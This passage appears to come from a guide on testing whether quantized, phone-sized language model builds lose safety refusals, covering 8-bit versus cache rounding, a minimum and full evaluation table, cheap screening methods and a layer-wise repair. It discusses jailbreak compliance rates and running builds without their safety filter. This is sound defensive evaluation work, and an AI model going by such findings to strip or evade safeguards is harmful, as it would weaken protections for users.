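Small classifiers that fit on a phone may catch fewer harmful replies. The one-billion-weight Llama Guard missed nearly half of those in Abbas and colleagues' unusually difficult sample. A filter also can't restore a harmless answer that the model refused to write, and anyone who downloads the build can run it without the filter. If a product always includes a filter, the most useful evaluation tests the build with and without it.

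Skipping the test is easier to justify at 8 bits. Kaya recommends 8-bit builds where memory allows, because none of them significantly changed a rate after correction for multiple tests. The closest to significance was a GGUF build of Llama-3.2-3B, whose compliance rate on jailbreak prompts was 2.8 percentage points lower than its baseline's (p = 0.027 before correction, 0.11 after).

"8-bit" can refer to the weights, the signals between layers or the key-value cache. Kaya rounded only the weights. LLM.int8() also rounds the signals, and it raised SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate by about ten points. Qwen's large losses in the serving program came from rounding the cache. A short test is therefore reasonable for a build that rounds only the weights to 8 bits, but a build that also rounds the signals or the cache needs as much testing as a 4-bit build. An 8-bit copy of a three-billion-weight model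 takes up about 3.2 GB, which may be too large for a phone.

### A minimum version and a full one

Someone without the time for a full evaluation can still learn a lot from a smaller one.

| | Minimum version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 300 borderline harmful, 300 harmless lookalikes, 50 ordinary | 1,500 borderline harmful, 1,500 harmless lookalikes, 600 blunt harmful, 600 ordinary |
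| Models | Baseline and build | Baseline, null build and build |
| Human labels | One person reads both replies wherever the label changes | Two people also read a sample of pairs whose labels match |
| Breakdown | A list of the prompts that flipped | Results by subject and group |
| Published results | Two-by-two tables and every label | The same, plus the margins set in advance and the judge's error rates |
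| Smallest margin at 15% churn | About 6.5 points | About 3 points |

The minimum version leaves out blunt harmful requests because a build that has stopped refusing those will almost certainly have lost many borderline refusals too. This version can reveal a large loss but can't establish that a build is nearly unchanged. If the company in the example had used it, McNemar's test would have detected the 5.4-point loss only about 60% of the time. A volunteer could reasonably publish results from the minimum version with an honest description of its limits. A developer who claims that a build is as safe as the original, or who puts it on millions of phones, should run the full version.

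Screens that take less compute than safety tests are useful when there are many candidate builds. A very large rise in perplexity is reason enough to discard a build without a safety test. For the rest, KL divergence on the first tokens of replies to harmful prompts, or Kadadekar's screen for changes in how refusals begin, can help evaluators choose which to test first.

None of these screens can replace a direct safety test. In Kaya's study, half-strength rounding error changed how often Llama complied with jailbreaks, but the model would probably still have passed a perplexity check. Kadadekar concludes that, for the builds in that study, "retained quality cannot waive direct safety evaluation". A safety test also needs more than a handful of harmful prompts. If a build has lost 5% of its refusals, a test with 20 prompts that the baseline refuses has a 36% chance of showing no loss.

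Xu and colleagues use 20 prompts for a different purpose, to help choose a repair for a model with a compressed cache. They first round one layer at a time, with at least 50 prompts, to find where refusals are most fragile. They then use the 20 prompts to compare coarse and fine rounding in that layer and decide whether to round more finely or keep some layers at 16 bits. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on a graphics card and recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals. Because the repaired model is a new build, it needs its own safety test.

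A company with ten candidate builds and time to test only three can use screens to choose which three to test. It should then ship a build that passed the test, even if an untested build did well on a screen.
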